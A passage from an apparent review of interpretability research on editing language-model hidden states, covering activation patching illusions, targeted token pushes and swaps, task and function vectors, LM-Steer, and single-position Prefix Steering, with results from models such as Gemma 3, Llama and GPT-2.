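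Makelov and colleagues show that a partial transplant along one direction can produce the expected answer even if the model does not normally use that direction. Whole-state transplants do not have this weakness. Their toy network takes a number x, computes three hidden values (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second plus the third, which equals x. The first value varies with the input but never affects the output, and the second could affect the output but is always zero, so only the third passes the input to the output.

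Suppose the recipient's input is 1 and the donor's is 5, so their hidden values are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). If we patch along the direction halfway between the first two axes, the recipient's hidden values become (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the donor's answer. The patch activated the second value through the difference in the first, and left the third, which normally carries the number, unchanged.

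Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small. Their prompt introduces Mary and John, then ends just before naming the person John gave milk to, so the model should predict "Mary". They tried to raise John's logit above Mary's by transplanting information about the order of the names, and measured how much the gap between the two logits shrank. In the hidden layer of one MLP, replacing all the values widened the gap by 8%, but patching along a single trained direction shrank it by 46.7%. Much of that direction consisted of a component that the MLP's output matrix maps to zero. When the researchers removed this component, patching shrank the gap by only 13.5%.

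Whole-state and single-direction transplants both worked in the residual stream at the last token. The whole-state transplant shrank the gap by 123.6% and the single-direction transplant by 140.7%, where anything above 100% means that the preference reversed on average. Makelov and colleagues argue that the residual stream is less prone to the illusion. This is plausible because many later components use the stream, and a direction is less likely to have no effect on any of them than to have no effect on a single matrix's output.

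In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that the definition of an illusion is too broad, because it can include even intuitive and desirable explanations. They attribute the practical examples to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. The toy network gives some support to the objection about the definition, because rotating the coordinates of its hidden layer can make the supposedly illusory direction the one that carries the signal. Makelov and colleagues note this themselves, but reply that in a real transformer such a rotation would have to mix values from different components.

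The danger seems limited for the calendar questions. Feucht and colleagues patched the residual stream, and whole-state transplants had already pointed to the same position and nearby layers. The researchers also trained the directions separately for each task, so the training did not require a state from a month question to produce 14 in an addition prompt. The weekday results are harder to interpret because the transplanted sums came out four too high, for reasons the researchers could not fully explain.

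## Edits that make the model output a chosen token

A targeted edit changes one chosen part of a state and often needs no donor prompt, whereas a transplant carries over everything the donor prompt put into the state. The experimenter picks a position, a layer, a direction and a strength, changes the state there, and lets the remaining layers run. Almost any large change can disturb the output, so a careful experimenter also tries moving the state equally far in a random direction. If the chosen token becomes the top prediction after the targeted edit but not after the random one, the effect depends on the edit's direction and not only on its size.

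### Four kinds of edit

*MicroLens*, a study by Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, defines four edits. In the formulas below, h is the original state, h′ is the edited state, and d(w) is a unit vector representing the word w.

A push moves the state towards a word:

h′ = h + α ‖h‖ d(w)

The strength α is the length of the added vector divided by the length of the state. At α = 1, the two are equally long, so adding a vector at right angles to the state turns the state by 45 degrees.

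A swap replaces an old word o with a new word n:

h′ = h − (h · d(o)) d(o) + s |h · d(o)| d(n)

The dot product of the state and the old word's direction measures how much of the old word the state contains. The swap removes that amount and adds s times as much of the new word. Suppose the state is (3, 0.5, 2), the old word's direction is the first axis and the new word's is the second. With s = 2, the swap removes the 3, adds 6 to the second number and leaves the third unchanged, which gives (0, 6.5, 2).

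A copy overwrites the whole state with the state from another prompt, at the same layer and position:

h′ = h_other

This is activation patching, as in the transplant experiments.

The fourth edit adds the difference between the last-token states of two prompts, a and b:

h′ = h + α (h_a − h_b)

This difference, h_a − h_b, is a steering vector. Adding it to h_b with α = 1 gives exactly h_a, the same result as copying h_a into the run on prompt b. The edit is more interesting when the experimenter adds the difference to the representation of a third prompt.

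A push or a swap needs a direction for each word, and a lens can supply it. For the logit lens, the direction is the word's row u(w) in the unembedding matrix. For the Jacobian lens, it is J_ℓᵀ u(w), the small change at layer ℓ that, on average over many texts, most raises the word's score at the output. Both directions are scaled to length 1. The shortest possible edit at the output differs from both because it would also lower the score of the current top-scoring word.

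### Pushing the last token towards an answer

The experiments used Gemma 3 4B, an instruction-tuned model with 34 layers. Each prompt gave five worked examples and then a question such as "Q: France" followed by "A:", which the model completes with "Paris". One way to get "Tokyo" instead is to push the state at the last token towards "Tokyo". The other is to swap "France" for "Japan" at the token "France", so that the model computes the capital from "Japan".

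They tried both on four tasks, editing one state at a time at every layer. As a ceiling for the swap, they copied the whole state from a prompt that had "Japan" in place of "France". In this table, a push works from the first layer at which it makes the target the top prediction for at least 90% of items, and each swap figure is for the best layer:

| Task | Push along unembedding row works from | Push along Jacobian direction works from | Swap along Jacobian directions | Copy of the whole state |
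|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | layer 7 | layer 28 | 73% | 99% |
| Product to company | layer 6 | layer 30 | 45% | 95% |
| Word to antonym | layer 7 | layer 22 | 0% | 80% |
| English to French | layer 8 | layer 27 | 1% | 88% |

Random pushes succeeded for at most 4% of items at any layer. The push along the unembedding row worked best at layers 7 to 9, where it succeeded for every item. At those same layers, the push along the Jacobian direction succeeded for at most 7% of items.

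The unembedding row's success at early layers is surprising, because more than 25 layers still have to process the edited state. The researchers attribute this to the added vector passing through the residual stream almost unchanged, so that the output step decodes it as the word. The strength of the edit also helps, since at α = 1 the added vector is as large as the rest of the state at that layer.

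The failure of the Jacobian direction seems more surprising, because its definition is based on raising the word's score. But the Jacobian lens also includes effects on later tokens, which don't exist when the model chooses the next one. It also describes very small changes, while this push is large. For the same word, the two directions are nearly at right angles at layer 8, with an average cosine similarity of 0.06. The similarity rises to 0.31 at layer 20 and 0.79 at layer 33, which is consistent with the Jacobian push working in late layers.

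### Swapping the word that the model starts from

Swaps along the Jacobian directions succeeded more often than swaps along the unembedding rows. At the same layers, the Jacobian swaps produced the new capital for 73% of country pairs and the new company for 45% of product pairs, while the unembedding swaps succeeded for only 2% and 16%. Random edits of the same size succeeded for at most 1%. The successful swaps moved the state by only 1% to 5% of its length. When a swap failed, the model usually kept its original answer.

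Swaps along either kind of direction failed on antonyms and translation, although copying the whole state worked at least 80% of the time. The state therefore contained the word, but the Jacobian lens had no good direction for it. At a country's own token, the lens ranked the country first or second from layer 1 onwards. At layer 4, it ranked the antonym and translation words only about 200th at their own tokens. Words with more dictionary senses ranked lower. The researchers suggest that averaging over contexts preserves a word's consistent effects, which works for names but not for a word like "flat", whose effect depends on its sense.

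When asked for the antonym of "undue", the model answers "due". Swapping "undue" for "rural" with a strength of 4 changed the answer to "urban", but only at layers 18 to 20. At layer 12, the lens decoded both words' states as formatting symbols, so its directions were useless. From layer 21, later tokens had already received the relevant information from "undue". Of 100 antonym pairs, this was the only one for which the swap succeeded.

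### Texas, California and the two places where a word is readable

The prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" requires two steps, from Dallas to Texas, which the prompt does not name, and from Texas to Austin. The researchers wrote 46 such prompts about American cities and 51 about cities elsewhere, which ask for the capital of the city's country. The model answered 25 of the American prompts and 30 of the others correctly. Most of its wrong answers gave the state or country instead of the capital, such as "Florida" for the prompt about Tampa.

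In the American prompts that the model answered correctly, the Jacobian lens placed the state among its top five words at two positions, the city token and the last token, " is". The state typically appeared from layer 7 at the city token and around layer 23 at the last token, where its capital appeared around layer 27. Judging by these readings alone, the model seems to get from the state to its capital, such as from Texas to Austin, at the last token.

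The researchers then swapped Texas for California, or one country for another, with a strength of 4. A swap succeeded if the model named the new capital:

| Edit | American cities | Cities elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the state or country at the city token, Jacobian directions | 92% | 98% |
| Same swap along unembedding rows | 38% | 25% |
| Swap the city itself at the city token | 65% | 85% |
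| Swap the state or country at the last token | at most 8% | at most 22% |

In the Dallas example, the swap at the city token changed the model's answer from "Austin" (92% probability) to "Sacramento" (89%). The swap worked nearly as often as copying the whole representation at that token from a prompt about another city. Random edits never succeeded. Replacing Texas also worked better than replacing Dallas with Oakland, which suggests that the later layers rely on the U.S. state rather than the city's name.

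The same swap at the last token made the model answer "California", as expected if the swap pushes the model towards an output. By the layers in the mid-twenties, the Jacobian direction for "California" has begun to line up with the word's unembedding row, so the swap raises the word's score.

Up to layer 24, copying the whole state at "Dallas" from the Oakland prompt changed the answer, while copying the whole state at the last token had no effect. From layer 25, the reverse was true. This handoff from "Dallas" to the last token comes about three layers later than in the one-step question about capitals.

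*MicroLens* concludes that the model computes the capital from the representation of Texas at the city token and does not use the one at the last token. The evidence that it uses the city token's representation is strong. It is less certain that the model ignores the last token's, because the swap there also made the model favor "California" as an output, which could have hidden a smaller rise in "Sacramento". But the copies show that the last token's state already determines the capital from layer 25, so the answer may have been there in a form that the lens could not yet read.

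The prompts about other countries show that readings alone can mislead. In 77% of them, the capital became readable at the last token no later than the country did, as we would expect if the model had memorised the link from city to capital and skipped the country. But swapping the country at the city token redirected the answer 98% of the time, which would not happen if the model relied only on that memorised link. The model may still normally use both the country and the memorised link, with a strong edit to the country overriding the link.

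### Why the two goals need different edits

The architecture explains much of this pattern. An edit at the city token can affect the next-token prediction only through the keys and values that later positions read from it. The edit must therefore be made before those positions read the city information, and along a direction that the later layers use. An edit at the last token needs no further attention step. It only has to persist through the remaining layers to the output step, which compares the state with the unembedding rows, so those rows are the natural directions to edit along.

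To change an intermediate step, an experimenter has to find where the model uses it. If they edit the representation of Texas at the last token before attention moves information there from the city token, the edit competes with that information. If they edit it after the transfer, the model may no longer be using Texas.

These results come from one model and single-token words, and the researchers edited only short prompts that the model answered correctly. The same contrast appeared in a pilot on the smaller Gemma 3 1B. Pushes along the unembedding rows worked from layer 6 of 26, and pushes along the Jacobian directions worked from layer 21. But swaps of countries succeeded 90% of the time along Jacobian directions and 23% along unembedding rows.

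The researchers also looked for the final answer in the model's states at the question, before the model wrote any step-by-step reasoning. Among questions the model answered correctly, the Jacobian lens ranked the final answer first somewhere in the question for 92% of those needing one fact, 43% of those needing two, and 5% of object-ordering puzzles. The researchers did not edit these states, so the result does not show whether the model used the early answers.

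### Changing one digit of a sum

In Llama 3 8B, the final-position state is enough to determine a three-digit sum from layer 17 onwards. Yan used this to attempt a finer edit, which changes one digit of the answer and leaves the other two alone. Suppose the model is about to answer 423, and the aim is to change the tens digit from 2 to 5. The edit has four steps:

1. Take prompts whose sums have the hundreds digit 4. Average the final-position states for sums with the tens digit 2, subtract the average for all other tens digits, and scale the result to length 1. Call this direction d(4, 2).
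2. Do the same for the tens digit 5 to get d(4, 5).
3. In the run that would produce 423, replace the final-position state with h′ = h − β d(4, 2) + α d(4, 5).
4. Run the remaining layers. The target is 423 + (5 − 2) × 10 = 453, and any other number counts as a failure.

Unlike a swap, this edit removes a fixed amount of the old digit, regardless of how much of it the state contains. Yan chose the strengths α and β using a small set of examples and kept them fixed for the main test.

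The procedure is closely related to adding a difference. Let M(v) be the average state for sums with tens digit v. If all ten digits are equally common, the unscaled direction for v is 10/9 times the gap between M(v) and the overall average. Subtracting the unscaled direction for 2 and adding the one for 5 therefore changes the state by

10/9 × (M(5) − M(2))

The overall average cancels, and what remains is slightly more than the difference between a typical "5" state and a typical "2" state.

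Digit edits worked when Yan learned the directions from sums with the same hundreds digit as the sum being edited. Directions learned from sums in the 400s mostly failed on sums with another hundreds digit. Directions for the last digit also mostly failed when the tens digits of the two numbers being added changed. Larger changes to a digit made these failures worse.

A two-dimensional example shows how this can happen. Suppose the state in the 400s is (1, 0) for the tens digit 2 and (0, 1) for 5, and the model outputs the digit whose direction best matches the state. The edit from 2 to 5 then adds (−1, 1). In the 700s, suppose both states are rotated 90 degrees counterclockwise, so that 2 is (0, 1) and 5 is (−1, 0). Adding the old edit to the state for 2 gives (−1, 2), which still matches 2 better than 5. Rotating the edit the same way first gives (−1, −1), and adding that to the state for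 2 gives (−1, 0), the state for 5.

Yan estimated such rotations from the data. For each context, the digit directions form a table with one row per value. The method reduces each table to a few dimensions and finds the rotation or reflection R that brings the two closest together, which is known as the orthogonal Procrustes problem:

R = the orthogonal matrix that minimises ‖Φ_old R − Φ_new‖

where Φ_old and Φ_new are the reduced tables. After this rotation, the transferred directions worked almost as well as those learned in the new context. Random rotations, and rotations fitted to a wrong context, did not help.

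Yan fitted each rotation to the new context's own directions, and the rotated directions had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.99 with them. Directions that similar should produce similar edits, so the recovery is limited evidence that the model reuses one arrangement of digits in every context. Fitting the rotation on some digits and then editing others would be a stronger test.

The directions do become less similar across contexts in deeper layers. For the sum of the two last digits, their average similarity before any rotation fell from 0.94 at layer 17 to 0.41 at layer 28. The output layer is a likely reason, though Yan does not test this. Each of these three-digit sums is a single token with its own unembedding row, so turning 423 into 453 ultimately means moving from the row for "423" to the row for "453", while turning 723 into 753 involves two different rows. Before the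 output step, the model has to replace a direction that means "tens digit 5" in every context with directions for particular numbers.

Yan learned all the directions from the prompt form "Calculate: a+b = " and also tried them on three other wordings. Edits worked about equally well on two of them and much worse on the third. The study covers only one model and one kind of sum.

### Vectors that trigger a whole task

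A push specifies the token the model should output. In 2023, two research groups found vectors that instead specify a task, so the output token depends on the input word. Both groups started from in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt. For instance, given "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", a model can answer "Yellow" without being told to name colours.

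In *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023) copied a state from one prompt into another. They ran the model on examples of a task followed by a query, such as "Plum →", and saved the state at the last arrow after a middle layer. They then gave the model a different query, "Corn →", without examples, and replaced the state at its arrow with the saved one. Across 18 tasks and several models, the edited models reached about 80% to 90% of the accuracy they had with the examples in the prompt, compared with 10% to 20% when they had neither the examples nor the edit.

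The saved state contains the task and the word "Plum", but the answer fits "Corn". Layers above the edit can still read "Corn" from its own position through attention, so the edit has to come before the layers that do this. In the calendar experiments, the model similarly combined a transplanted number of days with the recipient's own weekday.

The vector can also override examples in the prompt. Hendel and colleagues gave LLaMA 7B examples of one task and inserted the vector for another. When the task in the examples was to return the last item of a list, the vector for "first item" made the model return the first item 78% of the time. When the task was to give the past tense, the vector for "-ing" forms made the model produce those forms 95% of the time.

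In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) first tried adding the average last-token state from prompts that demonstrate a task. When the prompt contained no examples, adding the average for antonyms after layer 12 of GPT-J made the model produce the correct antonym 24.3% of the time. They then built a cleaner vector from attention heads alone, because only attention heads bring information from the examples to the last token.

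To find the right heads, they shuffled the answers in the example prompts so that the task was no longer clear. They replaced one head's output at a time with its average from intact prompts, and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose. For GPT-J, they kept the ten heads with the largest average effect over all tasks. The function vector for a task t is the sum of these heads' average outputs on that task:

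v(t) = Σ ā(head, t)

Adding the function vector to the last token's state about a third of the way through GPT-J's layers raised average accuracy on six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5% when prompts contained no examples. The average-state method reached 9.5% in the same test. In Llama 2 70B, the function vector raised accuracy from 8.2% to 83.8%. These figures include only queries that the model could answer when given ten examples.

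Function vectors lost most of their effect in late layers. An edit that raises a particular word's score can still work there because the output step computes that score directly from the edited representation, but a function vector needs further layers to find the input and compute the answer. When decoded into vocabulary words, the vector for capitals gave names such as "Moscow" and "Paris", while the English-to-French vector gave nonsense. Todd and colleagues also built a new vector for antonyms that matched only the original's top 100 decoded words. Its accuracy was 4.8%, compared with 48.2% for the original.

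Some function vectors can be combined by addition and subtraction. Todd and colleagues took the vector for "copy the last item of a list", added the one for "give the capital of the first item", and subtracted the one for "copy the first item". The resulting vector should make the model give the capital of the last item. In GPT-J, it did so with 60% accuracy, compared with 32% when the model was given ten examples. A similar combination for antonyms reached only 7%.

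### What later work found

*Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) extracts function vectors from written instructions and other prompts, as well as from examples. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) instead selects the heads by how far their outputs on a task deviate from a predicted average. It then adds their combined deviation to the last token's state at one layer, as Todd and colleagues did with their vectors.

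*Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (Li, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) reports where in a prompt such vectors form in Gemma 3 models. The prompts alternated "Q:" and "A:". Inserting the state from the colon just before the answer into a new prompt could make the model perform the task there. States from the other formatting tokens almost never had this effect, although a linear classifier could identify the task from nearly all of them.

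More examples generally gave better vectors, but two of the 14 simple tasks were exceptions. Both involved counting, such as counting the colours in a list of three words. Even after 32 examples, their vectors recovered less than half the accuracy that the examples themselves gave. Li and colleagues suggest that counting may need intermediate results that one state at one layer does not contain.

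*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) tested vectors for 12 tasks in six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each vector was the average last-token state with examples minus the average without them. Vectors computed from one wording of a task usually worked on another. In the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, for instance, the antonym vectors had 74% accuracy both on the wording they came from and on other wordings.

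Nadaf's main claim is that steering works even where lenses cannot recover the answer. In that model, adding the vector for capitals after layer 4 gave up to 88% accuracy, but in the edited run the right capital was among the logit lens's top ten words in at most about 8% of cases. The scoring is a likely cause of this gap. An answer counted as correct if it appeared anywhere in the first five generated tokens, while the lens was checked only on the prediction of the first. In the first-letter task, the text could even contain the right letter by chance. A hidden code in the middle layers cannot explain the gap, because after the last layer the logit lens is the model's own output step.

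The same study better supports the idea that these vectors act as instructions. Most of the vectors worked best in fairly early layers, and their decoded words rarely included correct answers, even when the vectors were over 90% accurate. This agrees with what Todd and colleagues found in older models.

Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, propose that a task vector acts like a single example that is a weighted mixture of the examples in the prompt. From one such example, a simplified transformer without softmax can learn only a rank-one matrix W, whose outputs all lie on a single line. It therefore usually cannot learn both a mapping and its reverse. Suppose W turns x into y and y back into x. Both vectors then lie on that line, so y = c x for some number c. Applying W twice gives x = c² x, so c must be 1 or −1, which means W can only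 copy x or reverse its sign.

Dong and colleagues tested this prediction on Llama 7B with tasks that mix both directions, such as "a → A, B → b". The model switched the case of letters correctly every time with ten examples in the prompt, but 55% of the time with a task vector. Separate vectors for converting to upper case and to lower case scored 91% and 99%. Copying and antonyms were the exceptions among the mixed tasks, with task vectors scoring 98% and 73%, as the theory predicts if antonyms behave roughly like sign reversal. The failures are good evidence of a limit on task vectors. The rank-one explanation is less certain, because real models have softmax attention and MLPs that could in principle turn one instruction, such as "switch the case", into different operations for different inputs.

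More recent tests on harder tasks also show the limits of a fixed vector at one place. Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators*, compared both 2023 methods with an edit that works throughout the model. Their starting point is an exact formula for how examples change the output of one attention head:

u = w u′ + b

Here u′ is what the head would output if it could not attend to the examples, w is the share of attention that goes to all other tokens, and b is the weighted sum of the examples' values. If the head gives 75% of its attention to the examples, w is 0.25, so the examples shrink u′ to a quarter of its size and add b. Adding a fixed vector approximates b but does not shrink u′.

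The researchers averaged w and b over a set of prompts and applied them at every layer, to the query, the surrounding format and the generated tokens. They call the result a task operator. These are their accuracies for Qwen3 8B, with eight examples:

| Task | Examples in the prompt | No examples | Task vector | Function vector | Task operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 69% | 0% | 49% | 37% | 67% |
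| Upper case | 100% | 0% | 95% | 98% | 100% |
| Reversing a sequence | 67% | 0% | 9% | 21% | 60% |
| Removing duplicates | 77% | 0% | 9% | 57% | 66% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 91% | 59% | 74% | 64% | 79% |

To find out what the extra positions contributed, Xiong and colleagues restricted the operator to the fixed formatting tokens in the smaller Qwen3 4B. Accuracy did not fall on translation or upper case, but it fell from 39% to 8% on reversing a sequence and from 17% to 9% on removing duplicates. For these last two tasks, the examples also affect how the model processes the input sequence and each token it writes, so an edit to the final-position state before the answer cannot reproduce their full effect.

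## How an edit at one position shapes the rest of the reply

Most of the edits described so far aimed to change the next token or a short answer. A single edit made before the first token of a reply can also affect the last, even thousands of tokens later. The edit changes the stored keys and values, and it can change the generated text, which becomes part of the model's input for later tokens.

### The cache route and the text route

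Suppose we edit the state at " is" in "The capital of France is" after layer 20 of a 32-layer model. Layers 21 to 32 then compute that position's keys and values from the edited state, and attention at later positions uses them from the KV cache. We can call this the cache route.

The edit may also change the chosen token. If the model writes " Rome" instead of " Paris", it predicts all later tokens from text that contains " Rome". This text route influences the rest of the reply even if the edit has no other lasting effect.

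An edit can affect later tokens through the cache only if it comes before the last layer computes its keys and values. In a 32-layer model, an edit after layer 20 changes the keys and values in 12 layers, and an edit after layer 31 changes them in one. An edit to the final hidden state, or inside the last layer between its attention step and its MLP, changes none. These late edits can affect the rest of the reply only by changing the next token, so if the model picks the token it would have picked anyway, the rest of the reply stays the same. An earlier edit can change later tokens even if the next token stays the same.

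An edit can affect the rest of the reply through the token it produces and through the cache. To separate these effects, an experimenter can append the token from the edited run to the prompt and let the unedited model continue. The token alone is enough to produce any effect that remains, and the other effects depended on the cache.

Many steering methods repeat the edit at every generated token, which is called full steering. The effect of any one edit then doesn't have to persist through the rest of the reply.

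### A trained vector that mostly adds one word

Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, ran almost exactly this comparison. They froze a model and trained a single vector, which they added to the residual stream at every position in one layer. They trained it with reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers to mathematics problems. They repeated this for each layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and measured average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

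In the Qwen model, adding a vector at the last layer closed more than half of the performance gap between the base model and the fully trained one. The vector's direction was closest to the unembedding row for "To", with a cosine similarity of 0.37. Although the vector was the same at every position, it raised the probability of "To" most at the first generated token. When the researchers removed the vector and appended "To" to each prompt instead, accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points, about 75% of the gain from the vector. This may be because "To" tends to begin a worked solution.

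The vector for Llama had a weaker effect and mainly promoted "Step". With greedy decoding, appending "Step" to the prompt worked better than using the vector. Sinii and colleagues suggest that the vector also disturbs later tokens because it stays active after the first.

A vector one layer lower gave a larger gain, and it could in principle have acted through the cache route, by changing the last layer's keys and values. However, a vector trained just after the last layer's attention step did equally well in both models. That vector cannot change any keys or values, so the larger gain does not require the cache route either. In Qwen, most of the gain depended on the last MLP, which can respond differently to the same vector in different contexts. The lower vector promoted "To", words such as "calculations" in place of "solution", line breaks, and the markers that open Python comments.

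### LM-Steer

A method that edits only the final hidden state can compensate for the missing cache route by acting at every step. LM-Steer, which Han, Xu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Word Embeddings Are Steers for Language Models*, does this with a learned matrix W. It replaces each row u(a) of the unembedding matrix with u(a) + εW u(a), where ε sets the strength. If z is the normalised final hidden state, the new logit of token a is

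(u(a) + εW u(a)) · z = u(a) · (z + εWᵀz)

Changing all the rows therefore has the same effect as keeping them fixed and replacing z with z + εWᵀz. Han and colleagues edit z because this is faster and, in models with weight tying, keeps the input embeddings unchanged.

The matrix makes the edit depend on the context, so the penalty for a word can be large after one sentence and small after another. Adding a constant vector v to z would instead change a's logit by the same amount, u(a) · v, at every step. Han and colleagues call this fixed bonus or penalty for each word a soft blacklist.

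The LM-Steer paper tested whether the method reduces toxic language by sampling 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each of 10,000 harmless prompts. An automatic classifier scored the toxicity of each continuation from 0 to 1. In the smallest GPT-2 model, the average of each prompt's worst score fell from 0.527 to 0.296, while perplexity rose from 25 to 37. In GPT-2 Large, LM-Steer reached 0.249 and the soft blacklist 0.270, so fixed word penalties seem to achieve most of the reduction. LM-Steer can also change sentiment. With the smallest model, the share of positive continuations rose from 50% to 90% for neutral prompts and from 0% to 57% for negative ones.

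Han and colleagues acknowledge that LM-Steer suits goals that depend on wording better than those that depend on syntax or logical argument. Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026) used it as a baseline in *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens*, where Qwen3-8B had to satisfy two constraints at once, such as answering in French and in 10 to 50 words. LM-Steer succeeded in 18.1% of cases on one set of constraint pairs and 13.4% on another, and its output was often broken. Written instructions succeeded in 90.7% and 71.8% of cases, respectively.

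Radevski and colleagues attribute the failure to the hard constraints, since LM-Steer was designed for softer preferences. Their way of combining constraints may also have contributed. They stored the matrix for each constraint as a product of two thin matrices, say A₁B₁ and A₂B₂, and combined them as

(A₁ + A₂)(B₁ + B₂) = A₁B₁ + A₂B₂ + A₁B₂ + A₂B₁

Han and colleagues' method adds the full matrices, which gives only the first two terms. The other two terms belong to neither constraint. The failure is not specific to the output layer, since an ordinary steering vector at layer 10 succeeded in less than 2% of cases.

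### One vector that reproduces a sentence

The clearest evidence that the cache route can carry a lot of information is also some of the oldest. Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022), in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, asked whether a single vector could make a frozen model write a chosen sentence. They used the smallest GPT-2, which has 12 layers and states of 768 numbers. For each sentence x, they searched by gradient descent for the vector v that maximises

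Σ log p(x_t | earlier tokens of x, v)

They then gave the model only a token that marks the beginning of a text, added v, and decoded greedily. The sentences came from films, books, news and Wikipedia, and the researchers scored the output by BLEU, a measure of word overlap on which 100 is a perfect match:

| Where they added the vector | At which positions | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | all | 33.99 |
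| Layer 6, after attention | all | 100.0 |
| Layer 6, after attention | first only | 99.80 |
| Layer 7, after the MLP | first only | 99.25 |
| Every layer | first only | 91.72 |
| Just before the output step | all | 6.72 |

The low score in the last row follows from the arithmetic of the soft blacklist. A constant vector at the output gives each word a bonus that doesn't change from step to step, so it can make the sentence's words more likely but can hardly control their order.

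The rows for a single position are more informative. The marker is the only token in the prompt, so its position is the final input position when the model predicts the first word. The experimenters made no further edits after that. Many sentences start with the same word, and an unedited GPT-2 with greedy decoding would continue "The" the same way every time. The information that distinguishes these sentences must therefore reach the later tokens through the keys and values at the marker.

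The vectors were also easy to find. Subramani and colleagues ran the search from eight random starting points for each of 64 sentences. For 63 of the sentences, all eight vectors reproduced the sentence perfectly. Averaging each sentence's eight vectors still gave a BLEU score of 99.4.

This shows what the cache route can carry when someone optimises a vector for one exact text, but it does not show that ordinary steering uses the route as much. *Harnessing the Latent Space* (Subramani, 2026) reviews this work and a 2019 precursor on LSTMs, an older type of network that passes a running state from one token to the next. In the 2019 work, the researchers added the vector at every step. Their largest LSTM reproduced ordinary sentences almost perfectly, but it also reproduced random strings of up to 28 tokens, so part of the success came from how much a long list of numbers can store. Real sentences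 were still much easier to recover than random strings of similar length, so recovery also depended on what the model had learned about language.

In the 2022 study, researchers also tried a less exact kind of control. They averaged the vectors of 100 positive restaurant reviews, subtracted the average for 100 negative ones, and added a multiple of the difference to the vector for a new sentence. At 1.5 times the difference, "the desserts were very bland" became "the desserts were very tasty". The reverse edit at the same strength turned a positive sentence into a repetitive string about a bitter taste. This was an early example of the limits on edit strength, which the next section covers.

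### When an edited token can stand in for an added one

A written instruction is given only once, at the start of a reply, and doesn't need to be repeated because later tokens attend to its keys and values. In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) asked when editing an existing token can have the same effect on later attention as adding a prompt token.

They consider one attention head and a later token with query q. A token with key k has the weight exp(q · k / √d), before the softmax divides by the sum of all the weights. In the prompted run, the context contains the last input token, with weight a_n and value v_n, and an added token, with weight a_p and value v_p. In the steered run, the added token is missing and the experimenter adds a vector r to the state of the last input token. The two outputs are equal if the edited token has

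weight = a_n + a_p

value = (a_n v_n + a_p v_p) / (a_n + a_p)

Suppose the values are single numbers. The last input token has weight 1 and value 2, the added token has weight 3 and value 6, and the rest of the context has a total weight of 4 and an average value of 1. The prompted output is (2 + 18 + 4) / 8 = 3. An edited token with weight 4 and value 5 gives (20 + 4) / 8, which is also 3.

One vector can meet both conditions. Moving the edited state three quarters of the way towards the state of the added token produces the right value, because values depend linearly on states. The weight may still be wrong, so Zhu and Zhu add a multiple of a direction that the value matrix maps to zero, which changes the key and leaves the value alone. The theorem requires at least one such direction that affects the score with q. This requirement is mild, because the value matrix compresses a long state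 into a much shorter vector and so maps many directions to zero.

The same r also works for many other queries. The match stays exact if the query changes only at right angles to two particular directions, which leaves at least 126 dimensions free when keys have 128. For other changes, the error grows at most in proportion to the query's distance from this set. Longer prompts and steering more positions both add constraints. Measurements on 100 examples in OLMo 3 7B followed this pattern.

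The theorem assumes that, apart from the edit and the added token, all states are the same in both runs, including the one that produces the query. In a real model, an edit or an extra token in one layer changes the states in the layers above. The proof also leaves out normalisation and position encoding. It covers only a single head, whereas in a full layer one vector would have to satisfy every head at once, which may be impossible. Zhu and Zhu therefore claim only a local connection between prompting and steering, not that the two are equivalent over a whole reply.

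### Prefix Steering

The theorem motivated Prefix Steering, a practical method that edits the states at only a few positions, starting with the final prompt token. A one-token edit changes only the state at that position, while a five-token edit also changes the states of the first four generated tokens.

Zhu and Zhu tested it on Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 14 billion parameters and OLMo 3 models with 7 and 32 billion. Three of the five tasks were to refuse harmful requests, to write with positive sentiment and to be polite. The other two were to give the answer on the last line of a solution to a mathematics problem, either in a LaTeX box or in plain text.

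Zhu and Zhu computed the steering vectors from examples, not from the theorem. For the first three tasks, they averaged the final-position states of 100 examples of the desired behaviour and subtracted the average for 100 opposite examples. For the formats, they compared the same 50 problems with and without a written format instruction. They call such vectors highly correlated with those the theorem constructs in the main text, but describe the agreement as partial in the appendix. The theorem is therefore better seen as the inspiration for the method than as an explanation of its results.

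They applied the vectors in two ways. One adds a multiple of the vector to the state. The other, called COAST, rotates the state to a chosen angle from the vector without changing the state's length. Using 50 tuning examples, they chose the layer and strength that gave the most control while keeping at least 80% of the unsteered model's score for general ability. They measured this ability with the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU-Pro for the first three tasks and by the accuracy of the answers for the two format tasks.

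Editing one or five positions often kept much of the control that full steering gave, with a smaller loss of accuracy. Editing one position generally preserved more accuracy than editing five, but gave weaker control. Full steering still gave the strongest control in some settings. Written instructions worked well for sentiment, politeness and boxed answers, while steering did better on refusals and plain-text answers. Zhu and Zhu suggest that the models already tend to box mathematical answers, so a plain-text instruction has to override that tendency.

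The comparison with full steering is limited because, for added vectors, Zhu and Zhu tried only four strengths, each ten times the previous one. An intermediate strength might have suited full steering better. They also compared Prefix Steering on OLMo 3 7B with methods that weaken the edit gradually or adjust it at each token. Those methods gave more control in several settings but did not consistently improve both control and accuracy.

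A stronger edit at one position can partly replace weaker edits at many. If full steering adds λr at a set of positions, the matching strength at a single position j is approximately

β = λ × (total attention weight on the set) / (attention weight on j)

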